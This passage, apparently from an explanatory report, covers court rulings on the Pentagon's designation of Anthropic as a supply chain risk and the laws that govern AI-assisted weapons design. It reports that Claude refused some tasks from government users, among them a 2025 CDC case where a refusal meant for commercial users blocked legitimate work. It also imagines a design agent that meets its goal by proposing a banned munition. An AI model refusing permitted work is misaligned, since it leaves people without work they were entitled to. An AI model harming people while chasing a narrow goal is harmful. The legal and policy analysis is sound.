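| What they might do to a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the government have to show a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to two judges out of three |
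| Result | Judge Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

According to Lawfare, Congress passed section 3252 in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified military networks. The section's wording suggests a hidden enemy, and Lin found that a company openly insisting on a contract term did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing and violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public criticism.

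The government's evidence was weak. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the idea that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it, but the government's lawyers later backed away from that claim. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining reason was that the Pentagon didn't trust Anthropic, largely because of what the company had told the press.

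Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. He saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but concluded that they didn't matter under section 4713. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the judges thought Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but that the law before them didn't require one.

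Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should mean something of the same kind. Nobody would think a courtroom sign banning "knives, guns or other objects" also bans handkerchiefs. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

Henderson's argument seems stronger, because the majority's definition covers an enormous range of ordinary behaviour. National Law Review points out that a software company could count as a risk because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The majority would reply that the law has other limits, since the secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the judges accepted his findings on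 both points and let him make a "clean break" instead of examining Claude's uses one by one, so those limits may not constrain a future secretary very much.

The wording of the two laws only partly explains the different rulings, because both courts also had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Lin found that it had. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the company had advocated AI safety for years without retaliation. Much of the evidence was the same in both cases, although the courts were reviewing different measures and those before Lin went much further.

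The Pentagon may currently keep Claude out of its own systems, and its contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. Other agencies may use it, and contractors may use it in their other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending then.

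### Who has the better case?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and that an officer in the middle of an operation needs to know that a system will work. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The court noted that Claude had already refused some tasks that government users gave it.

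One such refusal happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to Lin's order, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in a war, but it shows that a refusal meant for one kind of user can obstruct another.

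Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replies that the company can't interfere with an operation, because once the Pentagon has installed Claude on a classified system, Anthropic can't access it, see how people use it or switch it off. The company can influence the model only before then, and the government tests every model before using it. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, describes filters that could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers who could monitor them. But Lin found that Claude Gov's monitor could only record risk scores, not block anything, and that Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

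The majority, though, was worried about training, which happens before the Pentagon gets the model. Government tests might miss a refusal that appears only in a rare situation. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a sound reason for caution, but it applies equally to the OpenAI models that were to replace Claude.

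Anthropic's other strong argument is that a real saboteur would have signed the contract without complaint and then secretly undermined the system. A company that openly states what its model won't do lets its customer plan around those limits or buy something else.

The two sides disagree less about authority than their language suggests. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its own suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company's model. Neither court ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. The Defense Production Act might have allowed the government to try, but Hegseth carried out the other threat instead. So a company may still refuse, and the remaining dispute is over how much the government may punish it beyond taking its business elsewhere. The Pentagon was entitled to look for a supplier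 with fewer conditions, but calling Anthropic a threat to national security and telling contractors to cut all ties with it went well beyond what that required.

### Was weapons design part of the dispute?

RedState, a conservative outlet, reports that Anthropic permitted the Pentagon to use Claude for "weapons development". But Loyola University Chicago's *The Government’s Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* reports that the dispute began because Anthropic refused to lift its ban on weapons development.

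The court record fits RedState's account better, although it doesn't confirm it. Lin's order doesn't include weapons development among its examples of what the January 2026 terms allowed, but she doesn't present them as a complete list. More importantly, she found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions and refused to drop only two. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic says in its petition for rehearing that it agreed to drop all the others. If so, Anthropic was apparently willing to let the Pentagon design weapons with Claude by the time the talks failed. The Loyola article may be describing the older terms, which did forbid it.

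Autonomous weapons are a possible exception. Opinio Juris describes reports that Anthropic wanted assurances against the "development or deployment" of autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Under those terms, Claude could help engineers design a drone's wings and motor but not the software that lets it attack people by itself. The phrase in Lin's order, "lethal autonomous warfare", seems to cover only their use. Either way, the dispute was about which decisions a machine should make in war and how far a government may watch its citizens, not whether an AI should design a bomb.

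The D.C. Circuit's ruling could still affect weapons design. On the majority's reading, a company that trained its model to refuse all work on nuclear warheads would be manipulating its product, whatever its reasons. Other officials besides Hegseth can use section 4713, so the energy secretary, who is responsible for the weapons laboratories, might be able to exclude the company too. He would have little need to, since a laboratory can buy another model or download one whose weights are public. One company's refusal is therefore unlikely to stop a government from designing weapons with AI, though it can keep that company out of the work.

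A contract term banning design work would also be very hard to enforce. Anthropic can't see what people do with Claude on a classified network, so it would have to rely on the customer's honesty. If the public wants a limit that doesn't depend on the customer, it will have to come from the law.

### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the closest thing to an international law on weapons design. It requires a country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers ask, for example, whether the weapon would cause needless suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target, and whether a treaty bans weapons of that type.

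The duty begins with study and development, so it applies during design, whether the designer is a person or a machine. An agent told to find the cheapest possible munition might pick one that injures people mainly with fragments that x-rays can't detect. A 1980 treaty bans such weapons because surgeons can't find the fragments. Even if the design met every requirement the agent was given, a competent legal review should reject it.

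The review does not cover the agent itself, because militaries do not attack with design software, which makes it hard to classify as a weapon or a method of warfare. Lawyers do not have to ask whether the agent invents data, who checked its work or what its goal left out, unless these matters affect how the finished weapon behaves. In that case, they depend on engineers who may not fully understand the design.

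An AI search also makes it less clear when the review should start. A lawyer can't examine thousands of candidate designs, and most will never be built. As in a hazard review, lawyers could set limits before the search and check the few selected designs afterwards.

Article 36 has large gaps even for weapons that people design. Each country reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no international body checks the result. The United States never ratified the protocol, although the Pentagon has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Britain and France stated when they joined that the protocol's new rules apply only to conventional weapons. Article 36 therefore gives little protection against a new nuclear warhead, the case that worries people most.

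### A directive about autonomy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before troops receive them.

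The directive doesn't ban such weapons, though many people believe it does. An autonomous weapon that passed the reviews would comply with Pentagon policy, and government lawyers would probably consider it lawful. This is another reason "any lawful use" gave Anthropic less protection than the Dorf on Law argument suggests.

The directive does cover some design work, but whether it applies depends on the kind of weapon, not on who or what designed it. It applies to a drone that chooses its own targets, whether an agent or people designed the drone. It adds no requirements when an agent designs an ordinary bomb or a nuclear warhead that only a human can launch, even if no engineer understands the design. The department can also rewrite the directive, because it is a department policy and not a statute.

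### What Congress requires

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The 2025 act also makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. These provisions all concern autonomy or launch decisions.

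An older law deals more directly with design. It requires the energy secretary to make a specific budget request for money to develop a new or modified nuclear weapon. This gives Congress a say in which warheads the laboratories develop, but not in whether they use AI to develop them. The rule works best when design is expensive. If agents on a computer the laboratory already owns could explore thousands of options for very little money, the laboratory might get a long way before it had to request funding.

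The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reports would also help weapons designers if they went to the Energy Department's laboratories as well as the Pentagon.

### The talks at the United Nations

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a binding agreement by 2026. The treaty's group of experts had to produce draft elements of an agreement in time for a conference of the treaty's members that November. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and several of the countries most able to build autonomous weapons have resisted a binding ban. Any resulting treaty would bind only the countries that join it.

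The draft probably wouldn't cover AI design either because, like the Pentagon's directive, it concerns weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention. It might prohibit an agent's design for such a weapon, but it wouldn't stop an agent from designing missiles for people to fire.

UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024 affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life (cited in Tech Justice Law's *Human Rights and Tech Organizations Amicus Brief Anthropic v. DOW*, 2026). That would include an AI system that designs weapons. But the resolution isn't binding, and it adds no inspection, licence or test.

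| Rule | Does it cover a weapon that an AI designed? | Does it cover the AI that does the designing? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, for countries that joined; Britain and France exclude nuclear weapons | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only if the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself | No |
| US defence acts | Mainly autonomous weapons and nuclear launch | No |
| Budget rule for nuclear weapons | Yes, if it is a new or modified nuclear weapon | No |
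| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Only if the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself | No |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 | Yes, in general terms, but it isn't binding | Yes, in general terms, but it isn't binding |
| Company usage policy | If the terms mention it | If the terms mention it, though the company may be unable to check |

The duty to negotiate disarmament under the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't regulate how countries design their warheads.

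Governments could fill much of the gap without a new treaty. A weapons review could require a record of which AI model worked on the design, what goal it was given, who checked the result and what evidence persuaded them. The Pentagon could add this to its existing legal reviews, and Congress could ask for the same record when the energy secretary requests money for a new warhead. The record could stay secret and still go to committee members and staff with clearances. Countries would still decide for themselves which weapons to build, but somebody outside the laboratory would know how much of the design work people had delegated to AI, and could refuse to pay for it.
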